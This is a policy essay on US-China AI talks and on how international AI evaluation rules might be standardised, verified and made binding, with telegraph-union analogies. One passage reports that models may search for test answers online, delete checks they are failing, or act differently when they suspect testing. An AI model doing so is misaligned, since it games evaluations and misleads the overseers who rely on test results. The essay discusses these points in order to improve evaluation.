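The United States and China have taken a first step towards warning each other about AI incidents. On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

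The telegraph delegates of 1875 agreed on what counted as a word, but the American and Chinese governments used different names for the subject of their talks. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI. The Chinese government's text, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces next to the American one, is almost identical but uses "AI".

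A chatbot's mistake may have helped bring American and Chinese negotiators together. Wang (2026), in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, retells a CNN report about an American intelligence analyst who used a chatbot that spring to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN published the story on 18 September, and the two governments' negotiators met two days later. Wang infers a connection from the dates, but neither government has confirmed one, and officials may well have planned the talks earlier.

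Wang also describes a disagreement about who decides when an incident is a serious threat to national security. China wants the obligations to be reciprocal and does not want the United States to set the threshold alone. A shared evaluation standard could help, for example by defining in advance which test results or failures require a notice.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of the meeting differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a weak source because it appeared on a news aggregator, describes an agreement on guardrails without specifying any. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi asked for AI to remain under human control. Both accounts could be true if the guardrails are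 few and voluntary.

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reported the most specific result. He told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). An evaluation body could do little with this promise, because it concerns how armies make decisions, which testers cannot check by questioning a model.

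The summits did not resolve the disputes over technology. The United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, BigGo Finance reports. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the disagreements over chips and export controls as unresolved. The American trade representative had said before the September agreement that chip controls were not up for discussion, according to Wang. Keeping chip controls off the agenda probably made the talks possible. The telegraph delegates in 1865 similarly left out legal disputes over cable routes.

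Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, is a more awkward dispute for an evaluation body. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of doing this to American models. Chinese officials responded and still attended the talks. But foreign testers collect a model's answers, so an American developer might fear that a Chinese institute would pass them on. A test of 500 questions with ten attempts at each produces 5,000 answers, which is little compared with what developers usually train on but could still be useful if the answers were long and difficult. A body could avoid the problem by having each country test models at home under common rules and exchange only the scores, much as the telegraph administrations ran their own lines and exchanged accounts. However, each side would then have to trust scores that it could not check.

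### What each side wants from standards

In 2026 the two countries also gathered their partners at separate summits. In late June the American government hosted a meeting in Washington of Pax Silica, its initiative to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI equipment. Ten new partners joined, including the EU, for a total of 24. Three weeks later China held its annual AI conference in Shanghai, where it also hosted the signing of the WAICO agreement. Between these meetings, both countries took part in the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva, but the United States sent a working-level official, who talked mostly about AI adoption and economic growth.

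The American government wants other countries to adopt American chips, cloud services and models. At the United Nations its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, and no other country joined him, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Still, the United States endorsed a declaration at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) interprets this as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global structures. American membership of the Evaluation Network fits this reading. Washington probably wants shared methods that make American models easier to sell without giving foreigners a say over their release.

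China wants a global framework in which developing countries have seats, and an end to the export controls. Xi called the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) an answer to the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO's main functions include harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). This work would help Chinese developers, who publish many of their models for anyone to download. World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by a group led by researchers from Beijing and Cambridge, calls for a system centred on the United Nations. It also argues that export controls have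 failed to stop the spread of AI and may weaken the countries that impose them.

Neither government seems to want its best models judged by an international body. Both would like standards that help their companies abroad, and each would rather write those standards than accept the other's. Participants in a Brookings discussion in July thought the two countries might split over standards for AI agents.

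Other countries are less willing to choose sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July. After the American government held up the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5, many Pax Silica members wanted assurances that they would keep their access to the newest American models. These countries have just learned that a supplier's government can cut them off, so they have a reason to want a body that neither power controls.

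### The unions' admission devices

The unions admitted almost any government that ran a post office or telegraph service. An AI evaluation body with an equivalent rule would admit any government with a testing institute. Most governments in 1874 had a post office, but few now have an institute that tests advanced AI, so the rule would exclude most countries at first. A government could also open a nominal institute just to get a vote, which would have been harder with a postal service. The body could guard against this by asking each applicant to complete a joint test with existing members.

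The rule would also revive the old quarrels about statehood. Taiwan supported Pax Silica's principles in a separate statement, and it could apply if it had a testing institute. The unions of the 1870s would probably have admitted Taiwan, but China would almost certainly refuse to join a body that included it. To include China, the body would probably have to limit full membership to states or find a vague label for Taiwan.

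Setting fees by country size would be harder than it was for the telegraph union, whose Bureau was cheap. A body that ran its own tests would need expensive specialists and computers. If it had a budget of $100 million and charged countries in proportion to their share of the largest AI supercomputers, the United States would pay about $75 million, China $15 million and everyone else $10 million. The United States could then close the body by not paying. *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), a post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, describes a design based on the physics laboratory CERN, whose members pay according to national income. That would spread the cost more evenly, but keeping the budget small would be safer still.

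Optional agreements would let the United States and China belong to the same body without cooperating on everything. The common rules might cover how to run an automated test and report the score, with separate agreements on mutual recognition, incident warnings and tests of AI agents. The Völkerrechtsblog post suggests a similar structure for WAICO, with a general convention, later protocols, and a frontier-model evaluation facility with its own voting rules. The Postal Union put its most valuable service, the ordinary letter, in the part that bound every member, but an AI body would probably have to make its most valuable work optional, since tests for dangerous abilities are what rivals least want to share. As a result, both powers could be members for years without learning anything about each other's strongest models.

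A neutral host country would help, but the usual candidates have ties. WAICO is in Shanghai, and Britain coordinates the Evaluation Network. Switzerland, which hosts the ITU and helps to organise the ITU's AI summit, belongs to neither the EU nor the Evaluation Network. The telegraph office in Bern handled notices and statistics that any member could see, but an AI office that held unreleased models or secret test questions would be a target for foreign spies, and a small state might struggle to protect it. This is another reason to keep the central office small and let members run the tests in their own countries.

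Any body would also need a security exception like the ones that let governments stop telegrams. The Völkerrechtsblog design covers only civil AI and leaves military uses to other treaties. Governments could separate military from civil radio because naval and commercial stations were different stations, but the same AI model may write advertisements and plan military operations. The American order of June 2026 set up a classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" and put the Treasury and two security agencies in the lead, while the standards agency NIST is only consulted. A broad exception could therefore remove the most capable models from the common system. One solution would be to apply the rules whenever a developer offers a model to the public abroad, whatever the developer's government does with a copy of it.

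### A small club or everyone at once

A few countries with good testers could form an AI evaluation body, agree on its rules and admit others later, or every country could join from the start. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) covers a slightly different question, whether one central institution or many separate ones should govern AI, but much of its evidence also applies to this choice.

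One argument for a single institution is that it would have more influence and cost less to take part in. Poor countries and civil society groups cannot afford to send people to every meeting, and several bodies would compete for the same few experts. Separate bodies can also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons for decades, although they are strong greenhouse gases that climate negotiators were trying to limit.

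Their evidence against is mainly about speed and depth. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. In the negotiations that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. They also expect a trade-off between how many countries join and how much those countries promise. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement of 2015 so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left. A central body that works badly can also block better ones.

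Supporters of small groups have made similar points since then. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) sees more promise in smaller and regional gatherings than in summits like the one in Delhi, where organisers expected a quarter of a million people. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) argues that only networks of separate bodies can keep pace with AI. Testing is specialised work, and an assembly of nearly 200 governments would probably spend most of its first years on training and funding, which most of them understandably want more than testing.

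The objection to a club is that its founders write the rules for everyone else. At the Shanghai conference, UN secretary-general António Guterres said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI. Hatz notes that critics of plans for clubs of advanced states fear a permanent division between countries, a complaint many also make about the nuclear non-proliferation system. Rivals can also start their own clubs. Several participants in the Brookings discussion worried that Pax Silica and WAICO together were encouraging people to see AI governance as a contest between two camps.

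The early Postal Union avoided some of this because it was a club open to new members. Its founders included recent enemies, and it gave France special terms because France was reluctant to join. Cihon and colleagues suggest a related approach for AI, in which a critical mass of countries makes separate agreements on different parts of the subject, so that powerful states can accept some and refuse others.

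The Evaluation Network could grow in the same way if it published its conditions for membership and let a Chinese institute help draft a rule before the members adopted it. A sensible first rule would be one on reporting, such as how many attempts a model had at each question. China could accept it without showing anyone an unreleased model, and the United States could accept it without creating a global regulator. Both would probably join a body like that and stay in it, because it would require little of them. Getting either to join a body that could inspect its best models would be much harder, and no other country currently has enough leverage to make them.

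## Could rules for evaluating AI be made binding in the same way?

When a telegraph office used the wrong code, the next office could not read the message, and both knew it within minutes. An institute that tests an AI model badly still gets a score, and nobody can tell from the score alone that something went wrong. The score depends on how the testers word the questions, how hard they work to get good answers from the model, how they grade those answers, and whether the model saw the questions in training.

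### One model, three scores

The Evaluation Network's first joint exercise, in autumn 2024, shows how easily this happens. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested the same freely available model, Llama 3.1 405B, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. The model got 96.4 per cent of the problems right in the American test and 89.9 per cent in the Singaporean one.

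The teams compared their code and transcripts, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called. They traced the gap to how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text, and to limits on the text's length. A model that runs out of space before stating its answer gets no marks, even if its reasoning was correct. After the teams aligned these details, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent and Britain's was 94.8, so about three-fifths of the mistakes that Singapore had first counted against the model were due to the testing method.

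On a second test, SQuAD 2.0, the scores differed even though nobody had made a mistake. The test checks whether a model can answer questions about a passage and say when the passage doesn't contain the answer. Britain gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3 out of 100. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The United States asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent time improving its instructions and got 82.7. A rule that only required members to run SQuAD 2.0 would have permitted all three of these honest results.

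### Saturation, contamination and elicitation

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science addressed these difficulties in its best practice document of July 2026. One of them is saturation, which happens when the best models all score so high that a test no longer separates them. An example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the best model scored 43.9 per cent when researchers published the test in 2020. GPT-4 reached 86.4 per cent in 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot get much above 93 per cent without cheating. A treaty that adopted MMLU in 2020 would have had a useful test for perhaps four years.

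Contamination occurs when a model has been trained on a test's questions, or on others in the same format, and so scores higher than it would on unseen ones. The Network's members suggest keeping the questions or the answers private. The telegraph administrations, by contrast, could print their rules for every clerk, because knowing how words were counted did not make a telegram shorter.

Capability elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, for instance by rewording instructions or letting it reason for longer. Testers will underestimate the model if they do too little of this, and overestimate it if they keep adjusting their prompts until the score on a particular set of questions goes up. The members therefore recommend dividing the questions into three sets. With 500 questions, a tester might use 5 to try things out by hand and 370 to tune the prompts and settings, then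 leave the last 125 unseen until the final run.

This makes the results less precise. If a model scores 80 per cent on 500 questions, the margin of error from chance alone is about 3.5 points either way. On 125 questions it is about 7 points, so a small difference between two countries' results might be due to chance.

### Who marks the answers

The members advise testers who compare models to always use the same marking scheme and graders, but say that how far to standardise the prompts depends on what the testers want to learn. A bank choosing between two models for its help desk should give both the instructions it will really use. An institute that wants to know whether either model could help a criminal should give each the prompts that work best for that model, since a criminal would do the same.

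The Network's later exercises suggest that a treaty would find grading hard to standardise, even if it left the prompting to the tester. In the second exercise, in early 2025, the members tested whether two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, would refuse harmful requests in ten languages. Another AI model graded the answers and people then checked them. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI grader and the people disagreed about 18.9 per cent of the answers in Japanese, 15 per cent in Telugu, and more than 5 per cent in six of the ten languages.

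The AI and human graders usually disagreed because an answer began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one example, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model explained what the test required and recommended legal advice. The AI grader accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human grader rejected it because it treated the plan as reasonable. Some human graders also changed their minds when they saw the same answer again.

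Some questions also meant different things in different countries. The Canadian testers pointed out that copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* expired in Canada in 2016, so a question designed to catch a model infringing it no longer tested anything there. The telegraph officials did not have this problem with a 15-letter word, because its length was the same in every country.

In the third exercise, in July 2025, the members tested agents. One part used about 1,500 tasks involving fraud or the leaking of private information, most of which the members had adapted from public test sets and translated. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that two AI graders disagreed with people on 23 and 28 per cent of the results, and were too lenient in most languages. The disagreements were most common in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A rule requiring every country to use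 the same grader would apply equally to all of them but give some much less accurate measurements.

### Settings for agents

The cybersecurity part of the third exercise gives some idea of which settings a common rule would need to fix. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports it in detail. Testers from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two models on 119 hacking puzzles. They agreed on a starting point of ten attempts at each puzzle and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. Each team then changed different settings, so the exercise does not show how much three institutes' results would differ on an identical test.

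Most changes made little difference. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, and neither removing a tool nor adding instructions had a significant effect. The number of attempts mattered more. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. On the easier set of 79 puzzles, one model solved 45 of them on some attempts but not on others. It would therefore look far stronger if a tester counted a puzzle as solved when any attempt worked than if the tester averaged all attempts.

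The models also ran into faults in the test machines on 13 to 40 per cent of the puzzles they failed. These faults may have lowered their scores, because the testers could easily have blamed the model for a failure caused by a broken file.

### A yardstick without prompts

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that needs neither prompts nor graders, which would avoid most of these difficulties. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, accepting that they would give competitors a clearer picture of its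 progress.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The purpose was to slow development when necessary.

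Perplexity, like the telegraph's word count, is a single number that anyone can calculate from agreed text by agreed rules. It also has the same problem of defining a word, because developers cut text into tokens in different ways. Two models that each give a sentence a probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰ predict it equally well, but if the first splits the sentence into 10 tokens and the second into 8, their perplexities are 2⁴, or 16, and 2⁵, or 32. A common rule would have to count by the character or the byte instead, and specify the text, which no developer should have trained on.

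Anthropic replied on 4 December. It published its own figures too, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, considers perplexity an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. It covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses the gains from the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers teach the model to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan also thinks that perplexity is easy to game and that a limit would push developers to do more reinforcement learning.

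There is some evidence on how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that, when the perplexity of the underlying model stayed the same, freely downloadable models improved on a general index of ability 52 per cent as fast as the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If this held for the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap would at best halve the speed of progress.

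Kaplan's objection seems right for a binding cap. A company can stay under a cap by making its model look worse on the agreed measure while improving it in other ways. It has less reason to do this if it only has to report the figure. Two rivals published such figures within two weeks without any treaty, which suggests that a duty to report would be much easier to obtain than a cap.

### How voluntary standards become law

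Even a good measure is not binding until a law or contract refers to it. Fort (2024) points out in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that most technical standards are voluntary, but governments can make them binding by citing them in regulation. The European Union does this with harmonised standards. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a system built to such a standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then prove in some other way that it meets those requirements, which is usually slower and riskier.

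A standard that carries legal weight should also be free to read, but ISO and the IEC fund themselves partly by selling their standards. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest required the Commission to release the ones in the case. Fort adds that ISO and the IEC typically revise a standard every five years, although a committee can start earlier. The MMLU benchmark went from hard to nearly useless in about five years.

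Trade law gives international standards some force. Under the World Trade Organization's (WTO) agreement on technical barriers to trade, a government that regulates a product must base its rules on the relevant international standard, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for its purpose. For example, the European Community let sellers use the name "sardines" for only one species, found mainly around Europe, while an international food standard also allowed it for other species with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines". Peru complained, and in 2002 the WTO's appeal judges ruled that the European Community should have based its rule on the standard, even though the standard was voluntary.

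The Evaluation Network could not easily use this route. The trade agreement counts a standards body as international only if all WTO members can join, and in a 2012 case about tuna labels the judges rejected a standard from a group that admitted countries by invitation. ISO would qualify, but the ten-member Network probably would not. Fort expected standards for measuring and testing AI to suit a small group of like-minded countries, so the group best placed to write them may be one whose standards do not count as international under the agreement. The agreement also covers only goods, and it is unclear whether a model that people use over the internet is a good or a service.

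Governments can act faster as customers, by refusing to buy from companies that do not follow a standard. NIST published security requirements for sensitive government information in 2015. They became binding on companies only when the Defense Department wrote them into its contracts, which required suppliers to comply by the end of 2017. At first the department largely relied on suppliers to report their own compliance. Inspectors found that many had not met the requirements, and the department created a certification programme in which outside assessors check some of the companies.

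This is probably the most likely American route for AI evaluation too. According to NIST, the Commerce Department has told its AI centre to help industry develop voluntary standards, and a purchasing rule could make them compulsory without an act of Congress. But the rule would bind only companies that want government contracts, and one government cannot use it to make another government's testers follow the same method.

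### A rule in three layers

A treaty could make rules for evaluating AI binding. The Telegraph Union divided its rules between a convention and regulations. AI would need a third layer that can be revised faster, because the content of a test goes out of date much sooner than a word limit. One recommendation from the Network's document shows how the layers might fit together. The members advise testers to make several attempts at each question, and to report how many they made and how they combined the results.

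| Text | Draft wording | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | Each member shall state, with every test result it sends to another member, how it obtained the result. | Governments, by amending the treaty |
| Regulations | For automated tests, the institute shall report the average success rate per attempt and the share of questions the model answered correctly at least once. It shall name the version of the annex it used. | The heads of the testing institutes at a yearly conference, unless a government objects |
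| Technical annex, version 1.0.0 | Five attempts at each question in reference set A. The AI grader may disagree with people on at most 10 of 200 sample answers. This version expires on 31 December 2027. | Any member, by a proposal that the others accept or leave unanswered |

Under these rules, an institute that asked 125 questions five times each would collect 625 answers. If 375 answers were correct and 100 questions had at least one correct answer, it would report both 60 per cent (375 of 625) and 80 per cent (100 of 125). A reader could compare either figure with another country's. The limit on disagreement between graders would be harder to meet if the results of the second exercise are typical. Disagreement would have exceeded the limit in six of its ten languages, and testers would have had to mark the answers in those languages by hand.

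How a change takes effect could depend on which part of the version number it alters. The Network's members recommend three-part numbers for test software, in which the last part changes for a bug fix, the middle part for an addition and the first part for a new design. A small central office could announce a bug fix, such as a correction to how a program reads the answers, and apply it at once. Additions could follow the telegraph's rule of tacit acceptance, with a deadline of six weeks instead of four months, which should be enough for institutes that exchange data every day. A new design would wait for the yearly conference.

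Under the telegraph rule, any member could block a change by objecting. A government whose developers did well on a saturated test could use this to keep the test in force for years. The expiry date prevents that, but a government that dislikes being measured could then object to every replacement until the old test lapsed. It would be safer to let an objection exempt only the country that made it, as the Telegraph Union did with urgent telegrams in 1875. The other members could then move to the new test, and they would know whose results they could no longer compare with their own.

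Even this modest rule goes beyond what the Network's members have accepted. They agree that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable. But participants at their December 2025 meeting in San Diego could not agree on how flexible a report template should be, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

### When a wrong result looks right

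A much worse weakness of the draft rule is that nobody would notice if a member broke it. When a telegram arrived late or garbled, the customer complained, and the offices' records showed where it had gone wrong. But if an institute reports that a model solved 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks when a careful test would have shown 70, the government that receives the figure sees no sign of a mistake and perhaps lets hospitals use the model. It may learn of the mistake only after an attack, and even then it could not be sure that the test was to blame.

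Singapore's first maths score, 89.9 per cent, was an error of this kind. Its testers found the mistake because two other institutes had run the same test on the same model. If Singapore had been the only one to run it, the score would probably not have been corrected.

Developers' complaints would not fill the gap. A developer will protest, hire experts and demand a new test if an evaluation makes its model look more dangerous than it is, but has no reason to say anything if the model looks safer than it is. Errors that let a dangerous model through would therefore be more likely to go uncorrected than errors that delay a release.

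Mistakes can also survive in published work that many people have read. Seah and colleagues report that raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, significantly lowered Model E's success rate but did not affect Model F's. The summary on the UK AISI website reverses the two models. In both accounts F gave up sooner than E, so the labels were not simply swapped throughout. At least one account is wrong, and readers will notice only if they compare the two.

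Sometimes the model or its supplier causes the problem. The Network's members warn that models may search for the answers online or delete a check that they are failing. Some behave differently when the questions suggest a test, and this can happen even if their output never mentions testing. A company that runs a model for customers may also use a compressed version that performs worse than the original. That alone can give two institutes different results for what they think is the same model.

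A government could protect its own developers without lying, by making the required five attempts and using the agreed marking scheme but writing poor prompts. On SQuAD 2.0, honest differences in prompting changed scores by more than nine points. The regulations could limit this by requiring two results, one with a fixed prompt, which would be comparable between countries, and one with the institute's best effort, which would be closer to what the model can do. A large gap between one institute's best effort and everyone else's would at least be a reason to question that institute's testing.

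### Checking without publishing everything

The most direct remedy is for a second institute to repeat some of the tests. If an institute reports 20 results in a year and four of them are false, a partner that repeats two chosen at random has a 37 per cent chance of picking at least one of the false ones. If it repeats five, the chance rises to 72 per cent. A government would have to expect its partners to discover false results eventually, which may be enough to discourage deliberate cheating.

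The members would first have to decide how large a difference is suspicious. The American and British maths scores still differed by 1.6 points after the teams had aligned their methods, so a much narrower tolerance would lead to accusations against honest testers. The members would also need enough institutes able to run the tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who did what in the three joint exercises. Eight of the ten members ran a model at least once. The published reports record no such role for Canada or Kenya, although Kenya's staff wrote new fraud tasks for the third exercise. In each exercise, the institutes that led the work also ran the main tests and built the tools for analysing them. A country that only contributes questions or translations has to trust the others' scores, so Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant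 direct access to the models.

Repeating a test on an unreleased model means showing the model to a second government. The United States and China would be very unlikely to agree to do this with their best models. Once a company has released a model, a foreign institute can buy access like any other customer. But the institute is then testing the public version with safeguards on, and its results come too late to affect the decision to release the model.

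Shared reference tasks would avoid this difficulty. Once a year, every institute could run the same questions on the same freely available model, as three of them did in 2024, and publish its score before the others' results are known. National measurement institutes, which keep each country's standards for quantities such as mass and length, have done something similar since 1999. Several of them measure the same object, and the published results show how far each was from the rest. An institute that did badly on the reference tasks could correct its methods before anyone relied on its other results. The tasks would catch carelessness much better than dishonesty, because an institute could do them perfectly and still falsify the result that mattered to its government.

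Published logs would make dishonesty harder. The Network's members recommend keeping every question, answer and grade, along with the model's version, its supplier and the settings. With these, an outsider can regrade the answers without running the test again, and may spot the kind of mistake that Singapore made. But publishing a log also reveals the questions, which future models may then train on. A log from a test on pathogens may contain usable instructions for making them, and a log from a hacking test may show which methods work. Canada's institute therefore wants testers to withhold such data, along with details of how they got round a model's safeguards, a practice AISI calls "selective disclosure".

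Outsiders could make some checks on a test log without it being published. On the day of a test, an institute could publish a digital fingerprint of its log, a short code computed from the whole file. If anyone later changed even one answer, the code would no longer match. An inspector from another country could then visit, confirm that the log was the original and read it without taking a copy. The fingerprint would not prove that the institute had run the test properly, and the inspector would still see the dangerous material.

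A binding rule is therefore most practical for tests whose questions and results can be shared safely, such as tests of general knowledge, mathematics and ordinary programming. Tests of whether an AI system can help with weapons or serious hacking matter more to governments and are much harder to check. Two institutes that already trust each other could repeat those tests under a separate agreement, but the other members would have to decide whether to accept the result without checking it themselves.
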